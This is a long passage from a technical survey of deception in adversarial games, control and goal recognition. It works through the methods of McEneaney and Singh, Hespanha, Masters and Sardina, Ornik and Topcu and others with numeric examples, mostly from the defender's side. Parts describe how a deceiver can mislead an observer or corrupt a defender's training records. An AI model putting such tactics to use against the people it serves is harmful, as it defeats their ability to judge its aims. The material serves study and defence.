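In the naive method, Blue treats Red's actions as random, with probabilities assumed in advance. Blue uses those probabilities to calculate q, picks the most probable state, and takes the action that would be best if that state were certain. This is risky against a deceiver because Red can influence which state looks most probable, although estimating first and then acting on the estimate is provably optimal for some control problems without an opponent.

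The risk-averse method also picks one state, but it favors states that would be costly for Blue. It chooses the state i with the highest value of

log q(i) + κV(i)

Here V(i) is the cost Blue should expect from state i if both sides could see everything and played well. The number κ (kappa) sets how much weight Blue gives to cost. Suppose state A has probability 0.8 and an expected cost of 4, while state B has probability 0.2 and an expected cost of 8.

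| κ | Score of A | Score of B | Blue acts as if the state is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | −0.01 | A |
| 0.35 | 1.18 | 1.19 | B |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 2.39 | B |
| 1 | 3.78 | 6.39 | B |

The choice switches when κ times the difference in loss equals the logarithm of the odds. Here the difference is 4 and the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, so 4κ = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and κ is about 0.35. At κ = 0, this is the naive method. At very large κ, Blue ignores its observations and always prepares for the state with the greatest loss.

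The formula comes from robust control theory, where κ = 1 is correct for a certain class of problems. The battle falls outside that class, so McEneaney and Singh had to find a good κ by trial. The best value also depends on the units of cost. If each point in the example became ten points, the switch would come at 0.035.

Both methods select an action as though one state were certain, so they can select only actions that are best for some possible state. If Red's whole force must be on one route or the other, placing one aircraft on each route is not best in either case, so neither method will split the aircraft, however unsure Blue is.

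### Keeping every belief that Red could have induced

When the state of a game is hidden, a player needs to consider the opponent's past moves to work out the current state, as Hespanha explains in *Application and Value of Deception*. This is unnecessary in chess, where a player can see the board. Because Blue cannot see the state, the deception-robust method considers every sequence of actions Red could have taken so far. For each sequence, it calculates the belief Blue would hold if Blue knew Red had taken those actions.

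McEneaney and Singh give each of these beliefs a score, Iₜ(q), and call the full set of scores the information state. The score is the negative of what it would have cost Red to induce the belief, so a belief Red could have induced at no cost scores zero. A belief that Red could not have induced, given what Blue has observed, scores minus infinity, which removes it from consideration.

In a small example with invented figures, Red's whole force is on the left or the right, with even prior odds, and an observer who is right with probability 0.8 reports "left". If Red does not use decoys, the probability that the force is on the left rises to 0.8. If Red plans to put decoys on the left whenever its force is on the right, and these fool the observer 80% of the time, a "left" report is equally likely wherever the force is, and the probability stays at 0.5. Blue does not know whether Red has such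 a plan, so it keeps both beliefs, 0.8 and 0.5.

| Blue's action | Cost if the force is on the left | Cost if it is on the right | Expected cost at belief 0.8 | Expected cost at belief 0.5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft left | 2 | 20 | 5.6 | 11 | 11 |
| Both aircraft right | 20 | 2 | 16.4 | 11 | 16.4 |
| One on each route | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If Blue assumes there are no decoys, the naive method sends both aircraft left. The risk-averse method does the same for any value of κ, because a known attack causes a loss of 2 on either route. The deception-robust method splits the aircraft, which limits Blue's expected loss to 9 under either belief.

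Now suppose Red loses 3 points for using the decoys. The belief of 0.5 then scores −3, and the worst case for sending both aircraft left falls from 11 to 8. Splitting them still has a worst case of 9, from the other belief, so Blue sends both left. Blue can act on the report because Red would have lost too many points by faking it. Blue switches from splitting the aircraft to sending both left when the penalty for using decoys exceeds 2 points.

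### Working backwards from the end

The example has only one decision. In a longer game, the expected cost of an action depends on what both sides do later, so McEneaney and Singh calculate it backwards from the end. Let x be the true state and C(x) the final cost. At the last step

V(x, q) = C(x)

At an earlier step t, suppose Blue holds belief q and takes action u. Red knows the true state and Blue's belief, so it picks the action w that leads to the highest expected cost for Blue:

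Mₜ(x, q, u) = max over w of Σⱼ P(j | x, u, w) Vₜ₊₁(j, q′)

P(j | x, u, w) is the probability of moving from state x to state j, and q′ is Blue's belief carried forward one step. Blue does not know x, so it averages over its belief:

Lₜ(q, u) = Σₓ q(x) Mₜ(x, q, u)

For each belief, Blue's best action minimises this average. Substituting that action into M gives Vₜ(x, q), and the calculation moves back another step. V depends on both the true state and the belief because a wrong belief worsens Blue's result. For example, if Red is on the right, Blue does worse when its belief has sent both aircraft left.

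During the game, Blue combines the two parts and takes the action u that minimises

max over q of [Iₜ(q) + Lₜ(q, u)]

I covers what Red may have done already, and L covers what may happen next.

The calculation of L optimistically assumes that Blue's belief will be correct at every later step, and it carries that belief forward without allowing for new observations. It therefore assigns no value to exposing a deception, for example by flying closer to a suspected decoy.

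### What the simulations showed

McEneaney and Singh varied κ from 0 to 10 and ran the battle 8,000 times for each point on their graph. The risk-averse method did best with κ between 0.5 and 0.6, where it beat the naive method, which trusts the most probable state. As κ rose further and made Blue more cautious, the risk-averse method's average cost climbed above the naive method's and levelled off where it would be if Blue ignored every observation. The deception-robust method had a lower average cost than the risk-averse method did at any κ.

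McEneaney and Singh do not state how Red chose its moves in the simulations. A deception that works well against one method may be a poor choice against another, so a fair comparison would let Red find its best reply to each. This is a bigger concern than chance. Blue's cost can't exceed 24 points, so the standard error of an average over 8,000 runs is at most about 0.13.

They also found the best κ by replaying the same battle thousands of times, which a commander cannot do. Blue knew how many units Red had, how they moved, how well stealth and decoys worked, and what both sides wanted. The result shows, in one small game, that reasoning about deception can help when Blue's model is right.

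The method also requires a lot of computation. In the worst case, the number of beliefs Blue must track is multiplied at each step by the number of options Red has. With ten options, that is 1,000 beliefs after three steps and a million after six. McEneaney and Singh consider it essential to discard unimportant beliefs along the way and suggest that the risk-averse method may be the practical choice for larger problems. RAID, the research programme on urban combat, nevertheless used a version of the deception-robust estimator.

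### When Blue should randomise

McEneaney and Singh prove that their chosen action is the best available, provided that

max over q of min over u of [Iₜ(q) + Lₜ(q, u)] = min over u of max over q of [Iₜ(q) + Lₜ(q, u)]

On the left side, Blue learns which belief is correct before it acts, while on the right side it has to act first. They call the equality of the two sides the saddle-point assumption, which means that Blue loses nothing by acting first. They admit that the assumption is hard to check for a given problem, but say that the theory gives no usable result without it.

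The two-route example shows that the assumption can fail. It holds if decoys carry no penalty, because both sides of the equality are then 9. If decoys carry a 3-point penalty, Blue can limit its loss to 6 when it knows which belief is correct, but only to 8 when it has to act first. Sending both aircraft left is still the best single action. But if Blue sends both left 56% of the time and splits them otherwise, its worst expected loss falls to 7.1, provided Red cannot predict which it will do. The deception-robust method always chooses a single action, so it cannot find this solution.

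Hespanha studied a game in which both sides have to randomise. Blue, the observer, attacks one of two targets, which Red, the deceiver, defends with three units. Blue's loss is 0 if the target it attacks is undefended, c₁ if one unit is there, c₂ if two are, and 1 if all three are, with c₁ and c₂ between 0 and 1. Red can leave each unit in the open or camouflage it. A natural deception is to camouflage two units at one target and show the third at the other, so that Blue attacks the target with two.

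Hespanha calls Blue's sensors trustworthy if they are at least as likely to detect two camouflaged units as one in the open. If the sensors are trustworthy, Blue should attack the target where it detects nothing. If they are not, and two units protect a target well enough (c₁ + c₂ is at least 1), Blue should ignore its sensors and choose a target by tossing a coin.

Blue may have reason to ignore a sensor even if it sometimes sees through camouflage. Suppose Blue's sensors detect two camouflaged units 40% of the time, one camouflaged unit 20% of the time, and one unit in the open 60% of the time. Under Hespanha's formula, Red's best strategy is then to camouflage everything half the time and show the single unit the other half.

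| What Red does | Blue detects units only at the stronger target | Blue detects units only at the weaker target |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflages all three units | 32% | 12% |
| Shows the single unit | 16% | 36% |
| Does each half the time | 24% | 24% |

In the last row, a detection is equally likely at either target, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and Blue learns nothing from it. If Red showed the single unit every time, Blue could learn to attack wherever it detected something. Red's best strategy here makes the sensors useless without making Blue confident of anything false. More generally, a Blue that understands the game can always ignore its sensors, so Red cannot raise Blue's expected loss above what it would be with no sensors. To do more damage, Red needs Blue to have a wrong model of the game.

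Trustworthy sensors don't always help much either. If c₁ is 0.5 and c₂ is 0.8, Blue's average loss without sensors is 0.65. Sensors that detect two camouflaged units 60% of the time and one exposed unit 40% of the time reduce this loss only to 0.62.

Deception also has a drawback for Red, which has to divide its units to create the false impression. If two units protect a target poorly (c₁ + c₂ is below 1), Red does better by keeping all three together more often. Blue's sensors then remain useful even if they are not trustworthy.

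Allowing both sides to randomise eases the saddle-point problem. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) covers games in which one player knows everything and the other has only partial information. It proves that an equilibrium exists, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own, and gives a step-by-step method for calculating its value. The same calculation gives a strategy for the better-informed player, here Red. Blue learns the best result it can hope for, but needs a further calculation to find a strategy that achieves it.

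### Solving larger games

Researchers have made these games easier to solve by organising the calculation around beliefs instead of listing every possible history. In *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016), a pursuer looks for an evader who can see everything. The algorithm builds the solution to each game from the solution to a game one step shorter, so it never has to write out the full tree of moves. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) describes solvers that tighten lower and upper bounds on the value of the game.

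Those methods still assume that one player sees everything. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, removed that assumption for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They proved that their solver comes within any chosen margin of the best strategy in finite time, although that time can be far too long for a battle.

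Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, solved a much larger game with a simpler kind of secret. In their version of American football, the attacking team knows whether it will run with the ball or throw it, and the defenders know only the probabilities. The game has 22 players and ten time steps. Even if each player chose from only ten speeds in each direction, the full tree would have about 10⁴⁴⁰ branches. They proved that, at any moment, the informed side never needs to randomise among more actions than it has possible plans. With two plans, its tree has at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, branches. They solved the game on a laptop in under 30 minutes, and in the solution the attackers hid their plan for the first half second.

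A player can influence an opponent's belief even when that belief remains accurate. Suppose Red is equally likely to run or throw. It expects to lose 5 points if Blue stays at 50-50, but only 3 if Blue's belief is at 80-20 in either direction, perhaps because Blue then commits too many players to one side. Red makes one opening move before 80% of its runs and 20% of its throws, and a different one before the rest. Whichever move Blue sees, it becomes 80% sure of one plan and is right 80% of the time, but Red's expected loss still falls from 5 to 3. Blue's belief averages 50-50 across the two moves, as Bayes' rule requires. With two possible plans, Red never needs to produce more than two different beliefs to get the lowest average loss, so two actions are enough.

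In the football game, however, both teams see every position and movement, and only the plan is secret. That makes it a good model of a feint but not of decoys or stealth, which falsify the positions. If observations are noisy, Red cannot set Blue's belief exactly, and the method gives only a lower bound on the value of the game. Ghimire and colleagues left the noisy case for later work.

Solvers have also become faster. The program in *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) can solve the rest of a game about ten times a second during play, so a player can adjust to disturbances such as gusts that push a drone off course. One part of the program decides when and how far to reveal the plan, and another finds the best movements given that decision. The method requires simple equations of motion and cost, and they tested it on games with eight state variables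 and ten time steps. It calculates the informed player's strategy, so in this setting it would help Red. Blue's strategy requires the separate calculation that Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues set out for the football game, in which the uninformed side may need one more action at each step than there are plans.

### Planning how the belief will change

The deception-robust method does not count the benefit to Blue of actions that would expose a deception. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this limitation for self-driving cars by including the car's belief in the state, alongside the positions. The planner can then work out how each possible movement would change the belief and what the car could safely do next.

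In one simulation, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A rider can move much faster in one direction, so the car has to identify which it is. The person switches between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements to hide this. The car turns left, and the person's response reveals a pedestrian. The car can then turn right and pass safely in front. This resembles Jones's advice to provoke the enemy into giving something away, except that the planner found the provocation on its own.

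At each moment, their planner prepares for the worst the person could do, excluding anything that only a very unlikely type of person could do. For example, if the car estimates less than a 20% chance that the person is on a Segway, it stops guarding against a Segway's speed until that probability rises again. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated drives that ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

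| Other person's behaviour | Car acts on the most probable type | Car guards against every type | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceives within the planner's limits | 40.7% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Deceives and breaks those limits | 62.5% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Heads for a goal, with some random error | 10.3% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The planner that guarded against every type failed to finish between 54% and 85% of its drives, either because it crashed or because it ran out of time. The middle row is the most relevant to military deception. In that row, an opponent who broke the planner's assumption made it fail more than six times as often, and Red would look for a way to do the same.

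The planner did better in a simpler version of the problem that Hu and colleagues could solve almost exactly. It had no failures in 1,000 drives when the assumption held, but failed in 3.3% of drives when the assumption was broken. For larger problems they trained the planner by trial and error, which gives no guarantee of safety. They also tested it on a state described by 200 numbers, but only at a single road junction.

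### Rules and payoffs that Blue has to guess

All of these methods need someone to specify what Red can do and what it wants. A mistake there can undo the benefit of the calculation. In the two-route example, suppose Blue believes that Red loses 3 points by using decoys, when Red actually loses nothing. Blue will send both aircraft left and expose itself to an expected loss of 11, when it could have guaranteed an expected loss of no more than 9.

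*Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026) models a game in which Blue crosses a road network to a secret destination while Red raises the travel cost of roads. Blue does not know which changes Red can make. Each side updates its beliefs by watching the other's moves. The table gives Blue's average travel cost when both play well.

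| Who has a secret | Blue's expected cost |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 18.76 |
| Only Red | 20.3 |
| Only Blue | 14.7 |
| Both sides | 18.41 |

In this network, Blue gained more from its own secret than it lost to Red's. A defender can therefore benefit from hiding its own intentions as well as from discovering its opponent's.

In another case, Blue's destination was known and only Red's type was secret. One type of Red could have raised the cost of a road early on, but this would have revealed its type because the other type could not do the same. It gave up the immediate gain and copied the other type until later. Unable to tell the types apart, Blue chose a compromise route with an expected cost of 17, compared with about 14.5 if it had known Red's type. Blue's belief stayed at its initial 80-20 odds throughout the ambiguous stage. Those odds were enough to keep Blue on the costlier route,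 and Red gains only from what Blue does, so Red did not need to push Blue towards 50-50, as earlier work had suggested a deceiver should.

Rostobaya and colleagues proved that their method finds a near-equilibrium in a finite number of rounds, but their examples are small, and both sides know the full list of possible secrets and the probability of each. *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) also lets both sides adapt to each other's inferences. In this model, the deceiver has a main task to complete while misleading the other side. Zhou, Ralston and colleagues found that leaked information changes how both sides play.

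Blue may also be wrong about which game it is playing. A hypergame models this by letting each player have a different, and possibly mistaken, view of the game. Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021), in *Metagames and Hypergames for Deception-Robust Control*, used hypergames to design defences for computer-controlled physical systems against long, stealthy attacks. Their strategies do not rely on detecting the attack to limit what the attacker can gain. They therefore depend less on a correct estimate than McEneaney and Singh's method does, though they still require some view of what the attacker could gain.

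Ariyur, Lawson and colleagues (2011), in *Deception Robust Control for automated cyber defense resource allocation*, proposed using the deception-robust method to direct a computer network's sensors and defences. The method is centralised, and they discuss the difficulty of adapting it to a distributed network.

Even if Blue knows the rules and can see everything, Red can deceive it by planning further ahead. Hespanha's example is chess, where human players used to beat computers by luring them into moves that looked good as far ahead as the program could calculate but turned out badly later. If Blue has to simplify its game to solve it in time, it is similarly vulnerable to an opponent who reasons more deeply.

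## Inferring a goal from behaviour meant to mislead

When Blue watches a feint, it sees Red's actions accurately but infers the wrong goal from them. Computer scientists call inferring a goal from actions "goal recognition". Older programs compared the observed actions with a library of stored plans and chose the closest match, which works badly for movement because there are so many routes between two places. Around 2009, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with an assumption that people take roughly the most efficient route to their destination. Under this assumption, a goal is more probable the more efficiently the observed path leads to it.

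### Scoring goals by cost

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, apply this idea to movement on a map. For each possible goal, Blue compares two costs:

cost difference = cheapest cost from here to the goal − cheapest cost from the start to the goal

The difference starts at zero. It falls by one for each unit of cost that Red spends efficiently on reaching that goal, and it falls more slowly or rises if Red goes another way. The goal with the lowest difference is the most probable. If Blue thinks all the goals equally likely at the start, a simple way to get probabilities is to make each one proportional to

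exp(−b × cost difference)

The number b sets how efficient Blue expects Red to be. Blue learns nothing from Red's movements if b is zero, but when b is large, Blue can almost rule out a goal after Red moves a few blocks in the wrong direction for it.

Suppose Red is walking through a town with a square street grid. It starts at (5,0), and its target is the west building at (2,8). Blue also guards an east building at (8,8), which Red can use as a decoy goal. Each building is 11 blocks from the start, and b is 1.

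If Red walks three blocks east and five north, it reaches (8,5). The east building is now 3 blocks away and the west building 9, so the cost differences are 3 − 11 = −8 and 9 − 11 = −2. The weights are e⁸ = 2,981 and e² = 7.4, which makes Blue 99.8% sure of the wrong building.

| Red's route to the west building | Blocks walked | Blue's belief while Red walks north |
|---|---|---|
| West 3, north 8 | 11 | 99.8% west |
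| North 8, west 3 | 11 | 50% each |
| East 1, north 8, west 4 | 13 | 88% east |
| East 2, north 8, west 5 | 15 | 98% east |
| East 3, north 8, west 6 | 17 | 99.8% east |

The first two routes are equally short, but one reveals Red's goal at the first step and the other keeps Blue undecided for eight blocks. Red can hide its goal without walking any farther because the middle street lies on a shortest route to both buildings. Misleading Blue adds two blocks to the route for every block Red walks east.

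The same trade-off applies on any map. At any point on Red's route, the logarithm of the odds for the wrong goal is b times the amount by which the detour to the real goal exceeds the detour to the wrong one, where a detour is the distance that passing through that point adds to the shortest trip. The detour to the wrong goal can't be negative, so to make Blue believe in that goal at odds of K to 1, Red must lengthen its own trip by at least ln(K)/b. Reaching odds of 403 to 1, a probability of 99.8%, requires at least six extra blocks.

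That minimum applies when Blue starts with even odds. If Blue already thinks the east building is three times as likely as the other, Red can walk up the middle street without a detour and leave Blue 75% sure of the wrong building. Heuer saw this advantage in reinforcing what the target already believes.

### Using the detour as evidence

A deceiver's wasted effort is visible, but Blue may see it late. On the 17-block route, Red's first 11 blocks are the shortest path to the east building, so Blue can't tell that anything is wrong until Red walks past the door. If Blue assumes that Red would have stopped at its real target, only the west building is left, and Red is still five blocks from it after its first step back. On the route up the middle, which adds no distance, Red is only two blocks from the west building after its first step west. An observer that remembers Red's path therefore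 gets more warning when Red takes the longer deceptive route, provided it hasn't already sent its reserve to the wrong building.

The cost-difference formula doesn't use that memory. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (2019), Masters and Sardina prove that the ranking of goals depends only on where the traveller started and where it is now. Airport security staff could therefore work out in advance which boarding gate is most probable from each point in the terminal, then make spot checks instead of following a suspect. But when Red has just left the east building and is one block west of it, the formula still gives that building a probability of 98%.

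*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) addresses this with a revised method that measures how inefficient the traveller has been and lowers the confidence of its predictions to match. A crude version would simply reduce b. One block west of the east building, Red has walked 12 blocks to reach a point 10 blocks from its start. Cutting b from 1 to 0.25 would lower the probability of the east building from 98% to 73%, though Blue would still favor the wrong building. A lost traveller also wastes effort, so inefficiency alone cannot show that Red is being deceptive.

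### How close Red can get

Masters and Sardina's example of deceptive path planning is a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five places while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. They measure the convoy's success by how far it still has to travel after its last deceptive point, which is the last place on the route where the real destination is not the observer's single most probable goal. The remaining distance matters because circling a false destination for an hour would prolong the deception without bringing the convoy any closer to safety.

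There is a limit to how close it can get. Around each goal lies a radius within which that goal is always the most probable, whatever route the traveller takes. Blue can calculate a minimum for this radius from distances alone. With two goals and streets that cost the same in both directions, it is

½ × (distance between the goals + start to real goal − start to other goal)

In the town this gives ½ × (6 + 11 − 11) = 3 blocks. The four deceptive routes in the table all reach that limit at (5,8), so the 17-block route doesn't bring Red any closer undetected, though it does make Blue more confident in its error. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) points out that Red should head directly for its goal once it is inside the radius.

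The radius gives Blue a guaranteed minimum warning, which it can compare with its own response time. If Red walks one block a minute and Blue's reserve needs six minutes to change buildings, three blocks give Blue only three minutes of warning, which is not enough however good the surveillance is.

These results assume that Red knows how Blue reasons and that Blue does not allow for deception. Much of the later work also studies small problems. According to *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), optimisation-based planners typically produce one path from start to finish, mostly for a single traveller in surroundings that don't change. A Red commander with 20 teams has many more ways to mislead, and Blue may change its defences while the teams are moving.

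### Steering what the observer believes

A deceiver following a route planned in advance cannot respond to changes in what Blue believes. In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) make the deceiver's reward depend on both its position and the observer's belief. The planner treats position and belief as one state, and it may choose a move purely for its effect on the belief. *Deception Game* used a similar method to help a self-driving car expose a deceiver.

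In the main example, robbers want to spend time at one of three banks, and the police do not know which. At any time, the police believe that one particular bank is the target. After each move, they keep that belief with probability 0.9. Otherwise they choose at random among the banks that the robbers have just moved towards or reached. The robbers gain 10 points for each time step at their bank while the police believe the target is another, and lose 10 for each step there while the police are right.

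Robbers who go straight to their bank and stay there eventually lose 10 points at almost every step. The best deceptive plan earned about 3.9 points a step over 2,000 steps. In that plan, the robbers stay at their bank until the police work out that it is the target, walk towards another bank until the police believe that one is the target, and then return.

Robbers who knew only roughly how fast the police learned still earned about 3.5. Robbers lost more when they could not see what the police currently believed. Some of that loss may be because Ornik and Topcu had to approximate the best plan for that case. In this example, Blue gains more by hiding its current estimate than by hiding how quickly it updates.

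Their second example combines movement with concealment. The traveller can camouflage itself but incurs a penalty for doing so, and the observer knows its goal but not always its position. The traveller approaches under camouflage and stays until the observer spots it. It then walks away in plain view and returns hidden. The observer's accurate sightings of the departure mislead it.

In both examples the same trick works indefinitely because the observer has no memory of earlier rounds, as Ornik and Topcu acknowledge. A human guard would probably notice the trick by the third repetition. The more recent *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) considers an observer that can learn.

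### Why steady control reveals the goal

Engineers usually want a vehicle to correct its errors smoothly and settle at its destination, a property they call stability. This regularity also helps an observer predict where the vehicle will stop. Suppose a drone covers a fifth of its remaining distance every minute. Blue sees it fly 200 metres in one minute and 160 in the next. The second distance is 0.8 times the first, so if the pattern continues, the drone will stop 200/(1 − 0.8) = 1,000 metres from where Blue first saw it. Blue can work this out while the drone still has 640 metres to go.

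Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2026), in *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation*, study how much of this regularity a vehicle must give up to hide its goal. Their simulated observer keeps 2,000 guesses about the goal's position and size and the planned arrival time, and reweights them after each position reading. The vehicle has 75 seconds to travel about 53 metres. It must stay within a set distance of its planned path while keeping the observer's estimate far enough from the truth.

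The vehicle steers partly along the path and partly towards the middle of the positions that the observer's guesses predict, because a reading from the middle does little to tell the guesses apart. When it cannot both follow the path and stay near the middle, it has to give priority to one.

| Priority | Time with too little secrecy | Time too far from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 7.0% | 5.5% |
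| Staying near the path | 8.2% | 0% |

Staying near the path reduced the vehicle's secrecy by about one percentage point, roughly the size of the spread reported for each secrecy figure, so the trade-off was mild in this test. It should become steeper as the permitted distance from the path shrinks, although Wang and colleagues have not proved that a tight enough limit makes hiding impossible. Blue would still do well to favor conditions that hold Red to a narrow route or a strict timetable.

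The vehicle also plans using its own copy of the observer, and Wang and colleagues do not say how the vehicle would check that the real observer works the same way. Their observer only watches and never acts to make the vehicle reveal more.

### Detecting a change of target

When Red appears to turn back from the east building, Blue has to decide whether the turn is real or just the result of a few bad readings. *Target Prediction Under Deceptive Switching Strategies via Outlier-Robust Filtering* (Meng, Li and Ornik, 2025) studies this problem for a missile that sets off towards one target and may switch to another.

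For each reading, Blue calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is if the missile has switched than if it has not. Blue doesn't know when a switch might have happened, so it multiplies the ratios from each possible switching time onward and combines the results. It raises the alarm when the odds of a switch pass a threshold. To keep the probability of a false alarm below a, Blue sets the threshold at (1 − a)/a, which is 999 to 1 for a limit of 0.001.

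A stricter limit means a longer wait. For small a, the average number of readings between the switch and the alarm is about

ln(1/a) / [φ + ln(1/(1 − d))]

Here φ is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per reading after a switch, and d is the chance that Red switches at any given reading if it has not already switched. Suppose d is 0.05 and a typical reading after the switch has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1 in favor of a switch. The delay is then about 15 readings for a false-alarm limit of 0.001, and about 10 for a limit of 0.01. If Red picks targets so close together that the ratio is only 1.1 to 1, the delay for the 0.001 limit rises to about 47 readings.

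Wild readings could trigger a false alarm, so the method uses an outlier-robust filter, which gives less weight to readings far from the missile's predicted position. In the simulation, each measurement had a 2% chance of being an outlier, and the filter used 12.5 times the usual noise variance for readings it identified as outliers. Ordinary noise was also severe, with typical errors of 0.24 to 0.32 units when the targets were only 0.45 units apart.

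The missile switched at time 0.1, and Blue took a reading every 0.01. Over 1,000 simulated sets of readings, Blue was almost certain of the switch after time 0.6, about 50 readings after it happened. Another version of the test, which needs no assumption about when Red tends to switch, usually detected the switch at around time 0.5.

These runs don't measure how often the method raises false alarms. Meng and colleagues set the 0.001 limit in advance, and every run they report contained a switch at the same moment. Blue also knew both targets and how the missile would steer towards each. A Red that walks up the middle street never changes its target, so this method has no switch to detect.

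### Making a suspect respond

Besides watching for longer, Blue can act and see how the other side responds. In Shen and How's *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a robot guards a checkpoint and has ten turns to work out whether an approaching person is hostile. On each turn it gives a hand signal, uses a loudspeaker or fires a flare, and the person stops or keeps coming. Harmless people keep coming 40% of the time after a hand signal, 25% after the loudspeaker and 10% after a flare.

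If a hostile person kept approaching 60% of the time whatever the robot did, continuing after a hand signal would favor hostility by only 1.5 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 after a flare. But the robot loses seven times as many points for firing a flare at a harmless person as for giving them a hand signal.

A hostile person who knows this will sometimes stop in order to look harmless. Shen and How generated a range of hostile types instead of trying to list every such trick. They varied how reliably the person picks moves that bring them closer and how closely the person imitates a harmless one. The robot practised against randomly chosen types from this range. Its training also rewarded it for being unpredictable, so that an opponent could not easily learn its routine.

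They then tested the robot against two opponents it had not met in training. One had learned to beat the robot and could see how suspicious the robot was. The robot did only slightly better against this opponent than a standard planning method did. The other opponent followed a handwritten rule. After a hand signal or loudspeaker warning, it advanced when the robot's suspicion was low and stopped when the suspicion was high. Against this opponent, the robot did much better than the standard method.

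Shen and How attribute the second result to the robot's unpredictability, but the opponent's handwritten rule may explain part of it. That opponent always kept walking after a flare, which harmless people seldom do, and the robot never fired a flare under the standard method. For this opponent, they also report only how strongly the robot suspected a hostile person under each method. A robot that suspected everyone would score well on that measure. The small advantage against the opponent that learned is a better indication of how the method would perform against an adaptive Red.

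The robot still needs an accurate model of harmless behaviour and a range of hostile types that roughly covers the real ones. Shen and How call the need to specify an opponent model a limitation. The methods in the previous section, which solve a game between the two sides, avoid listing behaviours but require Blue to know what Red wants.

### Changing the ground

Blue can also arrange the area so that routes to different targets separate early, which computer scientists call goal recognition design. In the town, Blue could close the middle street between (5,1) and (5,7). Both buildings are still 11 blocks from the start, but Red can no longer walk north without choosing a side. If Red takes the shortest route to the west building, Blue is now 88% sure of that target after one block. Blue's reserve can still move directly between the buildings, because the street that joins them stays open.

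Closing the street may backfire if Red can easily take a detour. Red can go north on the east side and cross over at the top, a walk of 13 blocks. Blue is then 88% sure of the wrong building, whereas before the closure it would have been undecided. The barrier helps most if the two extra blocks use up something Red can't spare, such as fuel or time in the open.

Where Red enters can matter more than any barrier. If the street is open again and Red enters at (2,0), directly south of the west building, the formula for the minimum radius gives ½ × (6 + 8 − 14) = 0. Every block Red travels north to the west building is also on a shortest route to the east building, so Blue still can't tell which building Red is heading for when Red reaches the west one. Whenever one target lies on a shortest route from the entrance to another, Blue has no guaranteed warning for the nearer target.

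Blue can also keep Red away from places that would make good decoy goals, but blocking access to only one of several may achieve little. When Ornik and Topcu barred the robbers from one false bank, the robbers used the other and earned almost as much as before. Barring them from both reduced their earnings substantially.

### When the real goal is not on the list

Masters and Sardina assume that the real goal is one of those Blue is considering. If it is not, Blue can be badly wrong even when Red is not trying to deceive. Suppose Red wants to reach a fuel depot at (8,3) that Blue has not listed. Red takes a shortest route, three blocks east and three north. When Red arrives, Blue is 99.8% sure that Red is going to the east building. The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to one, so evidence against the west building counts in favor of the east one.

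Blue can catch some of these cases by checking for wasted effort. If Red walks seven blocks east to (12,0), the formula still gives the east building a probability of 99.8%. But reaching the east building by way of (12,0) would take 19 blocks instead of 11, and the path is even less efficient for the west building. When Red's path is inefficient for every listed goal, Blue should suspect that its list is incomplete or that Red is deceiving it. This check doesn't catch the walk to the depot, which is also the start of a shortest route to the east building.

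Blue could add "somewhere else" to the list, as Stech and Elsässer's software does with its "Other" hypothesis, but it cannot calculate the cost of reaching an unspecified place. The observer in Wang and colleagues' simulation partly avoids this problem by spreading its guesses over the whole area. It could in principle find the depot, but it still assumes that Red is heading for a fixed place and will settle there. A patrol that marches towards the east building only to see where Blue sends its reserve has no such destination, and it achieves its aim as soon as Blue reacts.

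## When the opponent shapes what the system learns

Blue also keeps a record of what such patrols did and what followed, and uses it to interpret the next patrol. Red can therefore mislead Blue's current estimate and also corrupt the record Blue uses to work out what evidence means.

Suppose Blue has records of 20 past attacks. Its observers saw lorries on the left road before eight of the ten attacks on the left and two of the ten on the right, so Blue gives a lorry sighting a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the left. If somebody working for Red adds lorry sightings to four of the right-hand records that had none, the ratio falls to 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. Red could have achieved the same result without touching the database by sending lorries up the left road before those four attacks. Either way, Blue will give lorries too little weight before a real attack on the left, even if every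 future report of them is accurate. Unlike a false reading, which may affect only one estimate, a false record affects every estimate that uses it until somebody corrects it.

### Staging a habit

In a security game, a defender divides a few patrols among many targets. The attacker knows how often each target is guarded and chooses one to attack. Researchers have used these games to plan patrols against poachers. The defender often doesn't know how carefully attackers choose their targets, so it estimates this from past attacks. Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, study an attacker who exploits this learning process by behaving differently while it is under way.

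Their defender uses a model called quantal response, in which the probability of an attack on target i is proportional to

exp(λUᵢ)

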